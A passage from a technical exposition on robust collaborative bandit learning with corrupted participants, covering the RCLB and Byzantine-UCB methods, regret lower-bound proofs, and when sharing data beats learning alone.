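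The most relevant test for an honest learner compared RCLB, with 100 learners, ten of them corrupted, to an elimination method that a learner runs alone. RCLB had considerably lower regret whether the gap between the two best arms was larger or smaller than 1/√T, although the regret rose in irregular jumps when the gap was smaller.

In a second attack, the liars coordinate their reports so that the average of all M vectors is exactly −θ. A server that relied on this average would choose the worst arm. With α = 0.1, each liar has to send a vector of about −19θ to shift the average from about θ to −θ. The mean-based method failed again, while RCLB's regret stayed sublinear.

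The simulations show that the mean-based version is unsafe, since one successful attack is enough to show that. They cannot show that RCLB withstands every attack, because an adversary who knows the rule may find a better one. Both attacks seem better suited to defeating a mean than a median. The second relies on extreme values, whose size makes no difference to a median. In the first, noise often carries a reward across the threshold. On at least a third of the best arm's trials, the liar sees a reward below the threshold and raises it, which partly undoes the damage from the other trials. A stronger attack on RCLB would push all the false predictions for an arm to the same side, and only the theorem covers such attacks.

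The artificial data also satisfy every assumption of the theorem. All honest learners have the same θ, and the noise is bell-shaped. Mitra and colleagues report no error bars and did not release their code, so it is hard to tell how much the curves would vary between runs.

### Other rewards, contexts and noise

In the basic model, the average reward is a weighted sum of an arm's features. Often, though, the average reward follows a curve as that sum increases. The enjoyment of a meal, for example, may level off as the restaurant improves. Mitra and colleagues extend their method to such generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. A median of predicted rewards no longer works, because the learners' least-squares estimates assume a straight line. The server must instead estimate the whole weight vector robustly, so the noise part of the bound contains √(d/M). The theorem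 also requires α to be below about 0.28. Its bound is multiplied by the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest, because the weights are hard to infer from rewards where the curve is flat.

In another extension, the features of the arms change from round to round, as when restaurants change their menus every day. The best arm may then change too, so the server can't permanently drop any arm. It screens all of them again in every round.

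1. It computes a median prediction and a widened margin of error for each arm.
2. If some arm's margin is too large for the current stage of screening, everyone tries that arm.
3. If every margin is already tiny, everyone plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, that is, the median plus the margin.
4. Otherwise, the server sets aside the arms that look clearly worse and repeats the screening with a stricter standard.

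The regret is of the same order as for fixed features, and simulations with the same numbers of arms and features gave similar results. But the learners now have to report in every round instead of once per phase. The method also requires that all learners see the same features and that the adversary cannot influence those features.

The median works well for bell-shaped noise because a bell curve is symmetric, so its median equals its mean. But if a restaurant is usually mediocre and occasionally superb, the median falls below the mean even when nobody lies. For general noise, Mitra and colleagues replace the median with a kind of trimmed mean, which changes the α in the bound to √α.

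*Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019), which developed this trimmed mean, shows that an error of order √α is the best possible when we know only that the noise has finite variance. Suppose that α = 0.1 and that the noise is usually zero, but is +3.2 in one case out of 20 and −3.2 in another one out of 20. An adversary who replaces the large positive values with zeros lowers the mean by about 0.16, and the resulting data look genuine. In the corresponding example with α = 0.01, the mean shifts by 0.05, four times as much as an adversary could shift the median if the noise followed a bell curve.

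Mitra and colleagues conjecture that the √α in the regret bound is unavoidable as well. But that lower bound concerns single observations, and learners report estimates based on many trials. For any fixed kind of noise with finite variance, averages approach a bell curve as the number of trials grows, so the unavoidable regret from corruption may be smaller in a long run. The restaurant site also doesn't face the worst case, because ratings between 0 and 10 cannot have heavy tails. For such sub-Gaussian noise, the dependence on α rises only from α to α√log(1/α).

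The table gives the factor that multiplies √(dT) in each bound, with an example for M = 100, α = 0.1 and d = 5.

| Setting | Factor | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or changing features, bell-shaped noise | α + 1/√M | 0.20 |
| Sub-Gaussian noise | α√log(1/α) + 1/√M | 0.25 |
| Any noise with finite variance | √α + 1/√M | 0.42 |
| Non-linear rewards, bell-shaped noise | α√log(1/α) + √(d/M), times the ratio of slopes | 0.38 times the ratio |

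### An earlier method with regret of order T^(3/4)

Jadbabaie and colleagues studied a related problem in which each learner has its own options, as when diners live in different parts of town. In every round, each learner's options come at random from a shared distribution that may change over time. The learners can't all try the same option, so the server can't simply compare their reports on it.

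The algorithm, Byzantine-UCB, runs in about √T periods of equal length. During a period, each learner plays the option with the highest optimistic estimate, based on weights and margins from the server. At the end of the period, each learner sends the server a matrix that summarises the features of the options it played and a vector that combines those features with the rewards. The server takes the geometric median of the matrices and the geometric median of the vectors, then uses both to compute a new estimate of θ. The schedule is fixed because a corrupted learner that could choose when to communicate might do so in every round.

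The regret per learner is of order d·T^(3/4) for any α below one half, and the server doesn't need to know α. With d = 1 and T = 10,000, this comes to 1,000. The bound doesn't fall as the team grows, and it is much higher than the 100 or so that a learner who is never attacked could achieve alone, so it doesn't show that such a learner gains overall from sharing data. It is more useful to learners who are sometimes attacked and so can't rely on working alone.

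The larger power of T comes from differences between honest reports. Because the learners have different options, their sums differ by about √T by the end of a run. Averaging M honest reports would reduce these differences, but the proof for the geometric median only bounds its error by about the spread of a single report. To cover this error, the server adds a correction of order √T to the matrix, which makes the margins of error about T^(1/4) times as wide as in an honest team. This raises the regret from the ordinary √T to T^(3/4).

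If the server knows that α is small, it can do better by averaging before it takes the median. With ten possible liars among 100 learners, it forms 30 random groups of three or four and averages the reports within each group. Each average is less noisy than a single report, and liars can spoil at most ten groups, so the geometric median of the 30 averages is still reliable. The regret is then of order α^(1/4)·T^(3/4) + √T, ignoring a factor that is a power of d. That power is larger here because this version also adds random noise to protect the learners' privacy. In the example the sum is about 660 instead of 1,000. The sum depends only weakly on α, and its two terms are equal only when α is as small as 1/T, or one liar in 10,000.

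RCLB's bound scales better with both T and M, but it applies to an easier problem, in which all learners choose from the same arms and the server knows a limit on α. Jadbabaie and colleagues leave open whether T^(3/4) is the best possible order for their problem. The known lower bound, taken from learning without corruption, is only of order √T. Both methods also assume that the server is honest. Hu and colleagues point out this dependence on a central coordinator in earlier work on corrupted learners in linear bandits.

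## Why the additive term cannot be removed

Replacing the median with a better rule cannot remove the α√T term from RCLB's regret bound, at least for methods that make every learner play the same arm in each round. Mitra and colleagues prove a lower bound by constructing two bandit problems with different best arms, and a way of lying that makes the reports look the same in both. Whatever the server does, each honest learner has regret of order α√T in at least one of the two problems.

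### Two problems with the same reports

Suppose the diners already know how good restaurant A is and have to find out whether restaurant B is slightly worse or slightly better. The proof then has five steps.

1. Restaurant A averages δ/2. Restaurant B averages 0 in the first problem and δ in the second. A is therefore the best choice in the first problem and B in the second, and the gap Δ is δ/2 in both.
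2. Each learner is corrupted with probability α, independently of the others. Corrupted learners report truthfully about A but invent their ratings of B. They invent them in such a way that the reports of a learner picked at random follow the same distribution in both problems.
3. The learners' reports are independent of one another, so the reports of all M learners together also follow the same distribution in both problems. This is true whether M is ten or ten million.
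4. The server therefore picks B equally often, on average, in both problems. If it picks B in a share f of the rounds, the regret is f·Tδ/2 in the first problem and (1 − f)·Tδ/2 in the second. These add up to Tδ/2, so one of them is at least Tδ/4.
5. The liars can keep this up for all T rounds if δ is of order α/√T. Substituting this into Tδ/4 gives a regret of order α√T.

A's quality has to lie between the two possible qualities of B because a wrong estimate of B's quality adds to a diner's regret only if it changes his choice of restaurant. Proving only that B's quality is hard to estimate would therefore not show that regret is high.

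The proof also has to cover every possible way of exploring, so Mitra and colleagues give the server more information than any bandit method would have. By round t, it has seen t ratings of each restaurant from every learner, although each learner can visit only one restaurant per evening. If the server cannot tell the problems apart with all these ratings, it cannot do so with fewer.

### How large a difference the liars can hide

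The answer to step 5 depends on the total variation distance between two distributions. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have a distance of 0.1. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. If someone sees one outcome and guesses which of two equally likely distributions it came from, they are right with probability at most (1 + distance)/2, which is 55% for the two coins.

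Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of an honest learner's complete record of B, all T ratings, in the first and second problem. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the distributions of a liar's record. The reports look the same in both problems if

(1 − α)P₁ + αQ₁ = (1 − α)P₂ + αQ₂.

Some records are more likely under P₂ than under P₁. Honest learners send these records less often in the first problem than in the second, and the liars send enough of them to make up the shortage. In the second problem, the liars do the same for records that are more likely under P₁. The total shortage in either problem is (1 − α) times the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂, and the liars supply a share α of all records. They can therefore hide the difference between the two problems if the distance is at most α/(1 − α).

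This ratio reaches 1 when α is one half. At or above that value of α, liars can hide the difference between any two problems, so no method is guaranteed to find the best arm from reports alone.

The coin-flip example, in which B pleased either 5 in 9 or 4 in 9 of its diners, was exactly at this limit, because the distance between the two cases is 1/9 and α/(1 − α) is also 1/9 when α = 0.1. Permanent liars have a much harder task, because they have to hide a difference between whole records instead of single ratings.

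### The example in numbers

For bell-shaped noise with a spread of 1, the total variation distance between the two honest records is 2Φ(δ√T/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With α = 0.1, setting this equal to 1/9 gives δ√T = 0.28. Over 10,000 evenings, the liars can therefore hide a δ of 0.0028, and the regret is at least 0.0028 × 10,000/4, or about 7, in one of the two problems. Agrawal and colleagues found the same threshold of 0.28 for coin-flip corruption. Permanent liars can hide only a hundredth as much because their lies have to fit a record of 10,000 ratings.

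None of the liars' records look strange. An honest learner's average for B has a standard error of 0.01. In the first problem, where B's true average is 0, a typical liar reports an average of about 0.014. About one honest learner in 12 would report an average at least that high by chance. In the second problem, where the true average is 0.0028, a typical liar reports about −0.011, which is also about 0.014 from the truth.

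The mean of all the reports is then 0.0014 in both problems, and so is the median, because the combined distribution is symmetric around that value. This equals A's quality, so B looks exactly as good as A to the server.

The example also shows that a better rule than the median would not help a very large team. The most damaging attack on the median shifts it by about 0.14/√T, which is δ/2. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because any estimate of B has the same distribution in both problems while the true averages are δ apart.

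The theorem in the paper states a lower bound of cα√T with c > 1, but the proof gives only α√T/8, which is 1.25 in the example. The proof loses some precision by using general inequalities. The figure of 7 comes from calculating the distance exactly and using the identical distributions of the two sets of reports. The bound is of order α√T either way.

If each of 100 learners is corrupted with probability 0.1, the number of liars varies, usually between four and 16. Mitra and colleagues do not prove a separate bound for a fixed number, but their argument can be adapted. Suppose ten learners are corrupted but the adversary lets some of them behave honestly, choosing the liars as if each of the 100 lied with probability 0.05. This would require more than ten liars only about 1% of the time. Allowing for those cases, the same calculation gives a regret of at least about 3 in one of the two problems.

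### Sending learners to different arms

The theorem applies only when all learners play the same arm. A server might learn more by sending half of the diners to A and the other half to B, or by letting suspicious diners visit only A. Hu and colleagues describe earlier methods that divide the arms among the learners to limit the damage any one liar can do.

The proof doesn't cover such methods, but a standard argument extends it to them. We can draw all the rewards before the first evening and write them in a table for each learner, with T ratings of A in one column and T ratings of B in the other. When a diner visits B for the fifth time, he reads the fifth entry in his B column. This gives the same probabilities as drawing each rating at the time of the visit. For a liar, the B column contains invented ratings drawn from Q₁ or Q₂.

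The server's decisions determine only which entries it reads and in what order. Since the full tables have the same distribution in both problems, the entries the server reads also have the same distribution in both, however it assigns the restaurants.

The same argument applies to any exchange of messages. A liar can follow the agreed method exactly, visiting the assigned restaurants and answering every question, while treating the invented column as his own experience. So extra rounds of discussion don't help the others find out which problem they are in.

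However, this doesn't yet bound the regret of honest learners. When all learners play the same arm, they have the same regret, so it doesn't matter which are honest. But when they play different arms, an honest learner's choices may depend on his own ratings, which differ slightly between the two problems.

### Trusting one's own ratings

An honest learner knows that his own ratings are genuine, but the server does not. The following extension of the proof shows how much this knowledge can help him.

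Suppose a diner sees everyone's reports and then decides for himself where to eat. The reports of the others look the same in both problems, so only his own record can help him to tell the problems apart. The total variation distance between his two possible records is at most α/(1 − α), because otherwise the liars couldn't have hidden the difference in the first place. The share of evenings that he spends at B can therefore differ between the two problems by at most α/(1 − α). His regrets in the two problems add up to at least

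(1 − α/(1 − α))·Tδ/2.

With α = 0.1, one of them is at least 6.2, compared with 7 when everyone follows the server. Even if the diner ate at B on all 10,000 evenings, he would have only a 56% chance of correctly guessing which problem he was in.

An honest learner's own record is more useful when there are more liars, because they can then hide larger differences, which he is more likely to notice by himself. The table gives the lower bounds from this argument for T = 10,000.

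| α | Difference δ that liars can hide | Regret if all play the same arm | Regret of a learner who also trusts his own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00025 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.0086 | 22 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 0.019 | 48 | 16 |

A learner's own data can thus protect him from the worst effects of bad advice. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) proves that learners who filter their neighbours' reports never have regret worse than the bound for UCB1, a standard method for learning alone. But this guarantee doesn't remove the extra regret caused by corruption when α is small. Hu and colleagues' claim that filtering removes almost all of it is hard to reconcile with the argument above when the team is large.

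The argument also assumes that honest learners always see their own rewards correctly, which is not true in the model of Jadbabaie and colleagues.

### Expelling the liars

A server with long records might try to identify the learners who lie and ignore their later reports. This succeeds when the liars are careless and send reports far from everyone else's.

Expelling the learners with the highest averages doesn't work against the liars in the proof. Suppose that a learner's average for B is three standard errors above A's quality, higher than almost every other learner's. If the first problem is the true one, there is about a 57% chance that he is a liar. If the second problem is the true one, he is certainly honest, because all the liars in that problem report low averages. Expulsion would improve the server's estimate in the first problem, but in the second it would remove only honest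 learners.

The server also uses the reports to decide whom to expel, so it makes the same expulsions with the same probabilities in both problems. Step 4 of the proof therefore applies to methods that expel learners too.

A longer run helps the server detect smaller differences between the restaurants, but the diners' total regret still grows. If there are four times as many evenings, the liars can hide a difference only half as large, but the diners can make the wrong choice four times as often, so their regret doubles.

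The server could do better with information from outside the reports. If the others could verify every reward, as in Barnea and colleagues' model, the proof would no longer work. The server might also know that certain learners are honest. Qiao and Valiant mention a "semi-verified" model of this kind, in which a small amount of reliable data helps with learning when most of the data may be false.

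However, a few trusted learners are not enough to remove the α√T term. If k trusted diners share only with one another, each has a regret of about √(T/k), ignoring constants. This is less than α√T only if k is greater than 1/α², which means more than 100 trusted diners when α = 0.1. If there were ten and they all ate at B every evening, the average of their 100,000 ratings would still have a standard error of 0.0032, which is larger than the 0.0028 difference they need to detect.

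### The same limit in distributed training

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, had already found a similar limit for training a model on many machines. In their setting, each of M machines holds T data points, and a fraction α of the machines may send anything. The machines have to find the model parameters that minimise the average error on the underlying population. For loss functions shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point, no method can guarantee an error in the parameters below the order of

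α/√T + 1/√(MT),

however much the machines communicate. As in RCLB's bound, the first term comes from the liars and the second from sampling noise.

The proof is almost the same as the one for bandits. For the simple task of estimating an average, Yin and colleagues use a construction from earlier work on robust statistics, with two bell curves whose centres are of order α/√T apart. Corrupted machines send data that hides the difference between the curves, as the lying diners do. Mitra and colleagues say the resulting bound led them to ask whether the α√T term in bandits was also unavoidable.

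Multiplying this error by the T rounds of a bandit problem gives α√T + √(T/M), which is RCLB's regret bound for d = 1. The correspondence is rough because a bandit learner has few observations at the start and its errors may not affect its choice of arm. An error of order α/√t can shrink to zero while the regret it causes keeps growing. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) proves that the error in a reinforcement learning problem vanishes with unlimited data despite corrupted participants, but this does not rule out growing regret.

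Yin and colleagues also show that practical methods can match their lower bound on the error. In each step of training, every machine computes a correction to the model, and the central machine combines the corrections one coordinate at a time. A trimmed mean gives an error of the best possible order but requires an upper bound on α. A median doesn't require this, but its error bound has an extra term of order 1/T, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. The extra term doesn't change the order of the bound if each machine has at least as many data points as there are machines.

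One experiment tested these rules on handwritten digit recognition, with the training images divided among 40 machines. Two of the machines used false labels, replacing each digit y with 9 − y, so that 0 became 9. A simple model trained without corruption classified 88.0% of the test images correctly. With the two corrupted machines, accuracy fell to 76.8% when the central machine used the ordinary mean, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The small remaining loss doesn't measure the theoretical limit, because the lower bound assumes that corrupted machines send the most damaging reports.

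### Does the cost grow with the number of features?

RCLB's upper bound contains α√(dT), while the lower bound is α√T. Mitra and colleagues prove the lower bound with just two arms, so it does not show whether the extra factor of √d, which is 10 with 100 features, is necessary. The paper does not resolve this question.

When Yin and colleagues estimate d numbers at once, their lower bound becomes α/√T + √(d/(MT)), so d affects only the sampling noise. This doesn't show that the factor is unnecessary here, because each data point in their problem contains information about all d numbers, whereas a diner has to divide his evenings among unrelated restaurants.

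An extension of the proof suggests that √d is necessary, apart from a logarithm. It again assumes that all learners play the same arm. Suppose one arm has known quality δ/2 and d other arms have unknown quality. Either all d of them have quality 0, or exactly one has quality δ.

1. If the learners divide their evenings equally among the rivals, each learner visits each rival T/d times. The records are then shorter, and the liars can hide a difference of order α√(d/T) instead of α/√T.
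2. The liars now have to make d + 1 problems look the same, not just two. They can do this by filling in the missing records for all the problems at once, which reduces the difference they can hide by a factor of about √(2 log d).
3. If the learners spend at least half of their evenings on the rivals, they lose at least δT/4 when all the rivals are bad.
4. If they spend less than half, at least one rival gets fewer than T/(2d) visits on average. The chance that it gets more than T/d visits is then at most one half. When this rival is the good one, the learners therefore fail to discover it at least half of the time, and again lose about δT/4.

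In either case, the regret is of order α√(dT), divided by the square root of a logarithm. With 100 rivals, α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the lower bound is about 10, compared with 7 for the original pair of restaurants. RCLB's corruption term, α√(dT), is about 100 in this example, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two bounds grow at nearly the same rate but leave a wide range for the actual regret.

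### Problems with larger gaps

The hard cases in the proof have a tiny gap between the arms, of order α/√T. In the example the gap is 0.0014, so a diner who chose the wrong restaurant on all 10,000 evenings would lose only 14. The lower bound shows that liars can cause a regret of 7 in at least one problem, but not necessarily in every one.

If the gap is larger, the liars cannot hide it for the whole run, but we can repeat the calculation for two restaurants over a shorter period. When α is small and the gap is Δ, the liars can make the two problems look the same for about 2α²/Δ² evenings. During that time, the learners lose at least about α²/Δ in one of the problems. For α = 0.1, this gives the following figures.

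| Gap Δ | Evenings for which liars can hide it | Minimum regret in one of the two problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 195 | 1 |
| 0.0014 | 10,000 | 7 |

RCLB's proof gives a similar upper bound. The server drops an arm with gap Δ once the margin of error is below Δ/4. Each learner needs about d(α + 1/√M)²/Δ² trials to reach that point, so its regret is about d(α + 1/√M)²/Δ when Δ is the smallest gap. In a very large team this becomes dα²/Δ, so both results depend on α and Δ in the same way, apart from constants and logarithms. Corruption therefore adds little regret when one arm is clearly better than the others.

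These calculations still consider only the worse of two problems with the same gap. Mitra and colleagues ask for the greatest harm that liars can do in any given problem. A proof of this must rule out methods that do well on the given problem only because they ignore the alternatives, such as a diner who always chooses A without reading any reviews. *Regret Lower Bounds in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) proves such bounds, of order log T, for teams without liars. A similar result for teams with liars would show how much of the regret comes from corruption and how much from ordinary exploration.

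## When sharing still beats learning alone

RCLB's regret bound can serve as a rule for deciding whether to join a team. A lone learner's regret is about √(dT), and an honest team member's is about (α + 1/√M)√(dT). Joining therefore multiplies a learner's regret by about

α + 1/√M,

up to constants and logarithms. Sharing has a net benefit when this factor is below 1. The number of features and the length of the run cancel out, provided that T is at least Md.

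| Team size M | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

(One per cent of ten learners is not a whole person, so the entry for M = 10 and α = 0.01 describes a team in which each member has a 1% chance of being corrupted.)

Every factor in the table is below 1, and so is the factor for any team of more than four learners with α below one half. Under the rule as stated, sharing would help almost any team with an honest majority, but the rule leaves out constants that would exclude some of these teams, especially small ones.

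### How much a corrupted team can be worth

As a team grows, the factor falls towards α but never below it. An honest team of N learners has a factor of 1/√N, which equals α when N = 1/α². If a tenth of its members are corrupted (α = 0.1), a team of any size does no better than about 100 honest learners. This limit is 10,000 honest learners for α = 0.01 and about 11 for α = 0.3.

Teams approach the ceiling slowly as they grow. At α = 0.1, a team of 100 is worth 25 honest learners, a team of 400 is worth 44, and a team of 10,000 is worth 83. Because of the α√T lower bound, a better rule for combining reports could raise the ceiling by only a constant factor, at least if everyone plays the same arm and d is small.

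Hu and colleagues state a bound with no such ceiling. For two arms and a team in which everyone can communicate directly, it is of order 1/((1 − 2α)MΔ), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it keeps falling as M grows. But their method relies on a trimmed mean. If a tenth of the team lies, they can shift that mean by about 0.2 times the spread of the honest reports, however large the team is. The bound therefore seems too optimistic for very large teams.

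### Growing the team or screening it

Suppose a diner can join 25 trusted friends, an open site with 400 members of whom a tenth are liars, or a club of 100 trusted members. The factors are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 respectively, and lower is better. The open site is better than the group of friends because its size more than makes up for its 40 liars. The club is better still, even though it has only a quarter of the site's members.

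The club would also gain nothing by admitting strangers if a tenth of them were liars. Its factor would rise from 0.10 to 0.125 with 300 such strangers, and would still be 0.109 with 10,000. But the 25 friends would cut their factor from 0.20 to about 0.14 by admitting 375 such strangers.

Doubling a team reduces 1/√M by 29%, while removing half of the liars reduces α by about 50%. Screening therefore helps more than doubling the team once α√M is above about 0.6, which for α = 0.1 means a team of more than about 34 learners. At that α, doubling a team of 16 lowers the factor from 0.35 to 0.28, while halving the share of liars lowers it only to 0.30. In a team of 100, doubling lowers the factor from 0.20 to 0.17, while halving the share of liars lowers it to 0.15.

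Screening also turns away honest people. If the open site went from 400 members to 100, it would gain only if fewer than 5% of the remaining members were liars.

These figures assume that newcomers are as likely to lie as existing members. If the number of liars stays at ten while the team grows from 100 to 400, α falls to 0.025 and the factor drops from 0.20 to 0.075. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) tests both kinds of growth in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect which situations the learner meets next. Sharing remained useful in both cases. With a fixed proportion of corrupted learners, the error fell as the team grew, but a larger proportion raised the error at every team size.

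### When one arm is clearly best

The rule compares worst cases, which occur when the gap between arms is very small. For larger gaps, the earlier calculation from the width of RCLB's confidence interval applies instead. It gives a regret of order

d(α + 1/√M)²/Δ,

ignoring logarithms and the few trials of each arm that every learner has to make in any case. Mitra and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from steps in their proof. A lone learner's regret is about d/Δ, so the factor is now the square of the earlier one. For 100 learners with ten liars, it is 0.04 instead of 0.20. An honest team of N has a factor of 1/N here, so this team is again worth 25 honest learners, and the ceiling is again 1/α².

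The next table gives the regret for d = 1 and T = 10,000, with ΔT as the maximum.

| Gap Δ | Alone | Honest team of 100 | Team of 100 with ten liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

At a gap of 0.1, the liars quadruple the team's regret over 10,000 evenings, but the increase is only 0.3 because they can't hide such a large gap for more than an evening or two.

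At a gap of 0.002, the liars cancel the whole benefit of sharing. The factor of 0.20 comes from comparing the team's worst case, which occurs at this gap, with the lone learner's worst case, which occurs at a gap of 0.01. So a net benefit in the worst case doesn't guarantee a benefit on every problem, although little is at stake when the gap is this small.

### Constants in small teams

If the constant in the team's bound is c times the lone learner's, sharing helps only when c(α + 1/√M) is below 1. With α = 0.1, the team needs at least seven learners if c = 2 and more than 100 if c = 5, and no team is large enough if c = 10.

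Part of the constant comes from the median. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study bell-shaped data in which each observation may be corrupted with a fixed probability. Their result implies that the median of M reports with a spread of 1 is within 2.57 × (1.36/√M + α) of the truth with 95% probability, if α and 1/√M are small. The margin for one honest report is 1.96. For 100 learners and α = 0.1, the team's margin is therefore 0.31 times the lone learner's, compared with 0.20 under the simple rule. For ten learners, the same formula gives 0.69 instead of 0.42, though it may not be accurate for such a small team.

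The rest, which can be the larger part, comes from the bandit method itself. For their simulation with changing features, Mitra and colleagues plotted theoretical upper bounds of 3√(dT) for a lone learner and 17(α + 1/√M)√(dT) for the team. With 100 learners and ten liars, the team's bound is 3.4√(dT), which is higher than the lone learner's. The team's measured regret was still lower, so sharing helped in the simulation even though the two bounds do not show a benefit.

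The result also depends on how good the lone learner's method is. Hu and colleagues tested their robust method on a small network with two corrupted members and compared it with two methods that learners ran alone. Their method had the lowest regret, but one of the other two did about as well. They suggest that the network may have been too small to reveal the advantage of collaboration.

### When nobody knows α

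RCLB needs an upper limit on α, and a cautiously high limit can take away most of what a large team gains from its size. Suppose 1% of the learners are corrupted but the server allows for 30%. In a team of ten, the factor rises from 0.33 to 0.62. In a team of 1,000, it rises from 0.04 to 0.33.

For estimating a single quantity, the server can do nearly as well without knowing α. The median doesn't use α at all. For methods that do, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a simple procedure:

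1. Run the method with a series of guesses for α, such as 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Each run gives an estimate and a margin of error, which is valid if the guess is at least as large as the true α.
2. All the valid intervals contain the truth, so they must overlap. Choose the smallest guess whose interval overlaps with the interval of every larger guess.
3. Use the estimate from that run.

The error is at most about three times the margin the method would have if α were known. A variant reduces this factor to two, and no procedure that uses only the estimates and margins can do better.

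However, the procedure doesn't tell the server how large the error is. The intervals may also overlap for a guess that is too low, so the chosen guess is not a safe limit on α. RCLB needs a reliable margin of error before it can drop an arm, and Luo and Gao prove that such margins are much harder to obtain. If the server knows only that α is at most 5%, the shortest valid interval from n observations has a length of order

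1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/α)),

compared with 1/√n + α when α is known. Even if nobody lies, the first term remains. Going from 100 to 10,000 reports makes the interval ten times shorter if the server knows that everyone is honest, but only about 1.4 times shorter if it has to allow for up to 5% liars.

Honest reports centred on 7 can look almost the same as a mix of honest reports centred slightly higher and a few false low ones. The two cases differ clearly only in the far tail of the bell curve, where even a large sample has few observations. The server can't rule out the second case, so its interval has to cover both centres.

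Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, find that corruption still makes confidence intervals substantially wider when an adversary can shift the corrupted observations but cannot control their random noise. If the spread of the noise is also unknown, no valid interval from n observations can be shorter than order n^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, this is 0.1 for 100 million observations, compared with 0.0001 for clean data.

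With several dimensions, there is also a computational obstacle. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms needs about d^m observations in d dimensions, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to obtain a confidence region of width 1/√m. Halving the width quadruples m, which raises the required number of observations to its fourth power.

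These results concern estimation from a single batch of data, so they don't prove that regret must be high when α is unknown. A bandit method might tolerate some invalid margins, as the guessing scheme for a single learner with an unknown corruption budget does. But a server that uses RCLB can't infer a safe value of α from the reports alone, so it needs a limit on α from another source, such as an audit of some accounts.

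### When α approaches one half

Like RCLB's bound, the factor α + 1/√M doesn't show how quickly robust methods get worse as α approaches one half. Hu and colleagues' bound shows this through the factor 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.25 at α = 0.1, 5 at α = 0.4 and 50 at α = 0.49.

In a small team, the corrupted share can reach one half by chance. If each learner is corrupted with probability 0.3, a team of ten has about a 15% chance that at least half of its members are corrupted. For a team of 100, the chance is well below one in 10,000. The table's factor of 0.62 for ten learners therefore applies only if the team knows that no more than three of them are corrupted.

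### Checking shared advice against one's own data

Cheung and Lyu (2024) show in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that, without some limit on how misleading the team's advice can be, an honest learner cannot both follow it when it is good and return to learning alone when it is bad. They study a learner who starts with data from a source that may differ from its own problem, such as a company that is launching a product in Singapore and has sales data from the United States.

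Suppose restaurant A looks better than B by 0.1 in the shared data. A diner without the data would need about 100 meals at B to confirm this, losing about 10 in total. To gain from the data, he has to visit B much less often, say ten times. But the average of ten meals is off by about 0.3, so he probably won't notice if B is actually better by 0.1. If it is, he loses 0.1 on nearly every evening, or about 1,000 over 10,000 evenings. Any method that explores little enough to benefit from correct data makes too few observations of its own to detect when the data are wrong.

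Cheung and Lyu's method, MIN-UCB, requires an upper limit on the bias of the outside data. For each arm, it computes one optimistic estimate from the learner's own data and another from all the data, with an extra allowance for bias, and uses the lower of the two. If the outside data are plentiful and the limit is small, the combined estimate is usually lower and the learner needs to explore less. If the limit is infinite, the learner ignores the outside data and does as well as it would alone.

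In a team, a limit on α can provide this limit on bias, because it restricts how far liars can shift the median. This kind of fallback therefore depends on knowing something about α. MIN-UCB was designed for data that arrive before the first round, so its guarantee doesn't directly cover reports that liars can adapt during the run.

The UCB1 guarantee in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* covers continuing reports, but each learner must know f, the maximum number of its neighbours that may be corrupted. The learner averages its own record with its neighbours' trimmed reports, or uses only its own record if too few neighbours have enough data. If every learner has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, the bound on the honest learners' total regret is strictly lower than if they all used UCB1 alone.

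This protection leaves only a small guaranteed gain from sharing. The leading term of a learner's regret bound is never less than a quarter of UCB1's, however many neighbours the learner has. The guarantee compares upper bounds, not learners' actual regret. In some simulations where the network changed at random from round to round, honest learners did worse with the method than they would have alone.

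## A fixed corruption budget spread over a team

The results so far limit how many learners lie, but not how much. In the budget model, the adversary may alter the rewards of any number of learners, as long as the alterations add up to no more than C over all learners and rounds. A large team can cope well with such an adversary, because its honest data grow with its size and C does not. But if the team pools its data without any protection, an attack on one learner that uses little of the budget can mislead everyone.

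### The loss that a lone learner cannot avoid

In the earlier example of a restaurant that always deserves a 1 and another that always deserves a 0, the adversary hides the difference until its budget runs out, and a diner loses about C/2 whatever method he uses. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* gives a version where the adversary tosses a coin each evening and swaps the two ratings if it lands heads. This uses only half a unit of the budget per evening on average, so the adversary can continue for 2C evenings and cause a loss of about C. Knowing C doesn't help the diner, because the ratings during that time contain no information about which restaurant is better.

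Many standard methods lose far more than C. Suppose one restaurant always deserves a 1 and the other a 0.5, and a diner uses the ordinary elimination method, with a margin of error of √(log T/n) after n visits to each. If the adversary changes every rating of the better restaurant to 0, the diner drops it after about 150 visits. The adversary has used only about 150 units of its budget, but the diner never goes back and loses about 4,900 units over 10,000 evenings.

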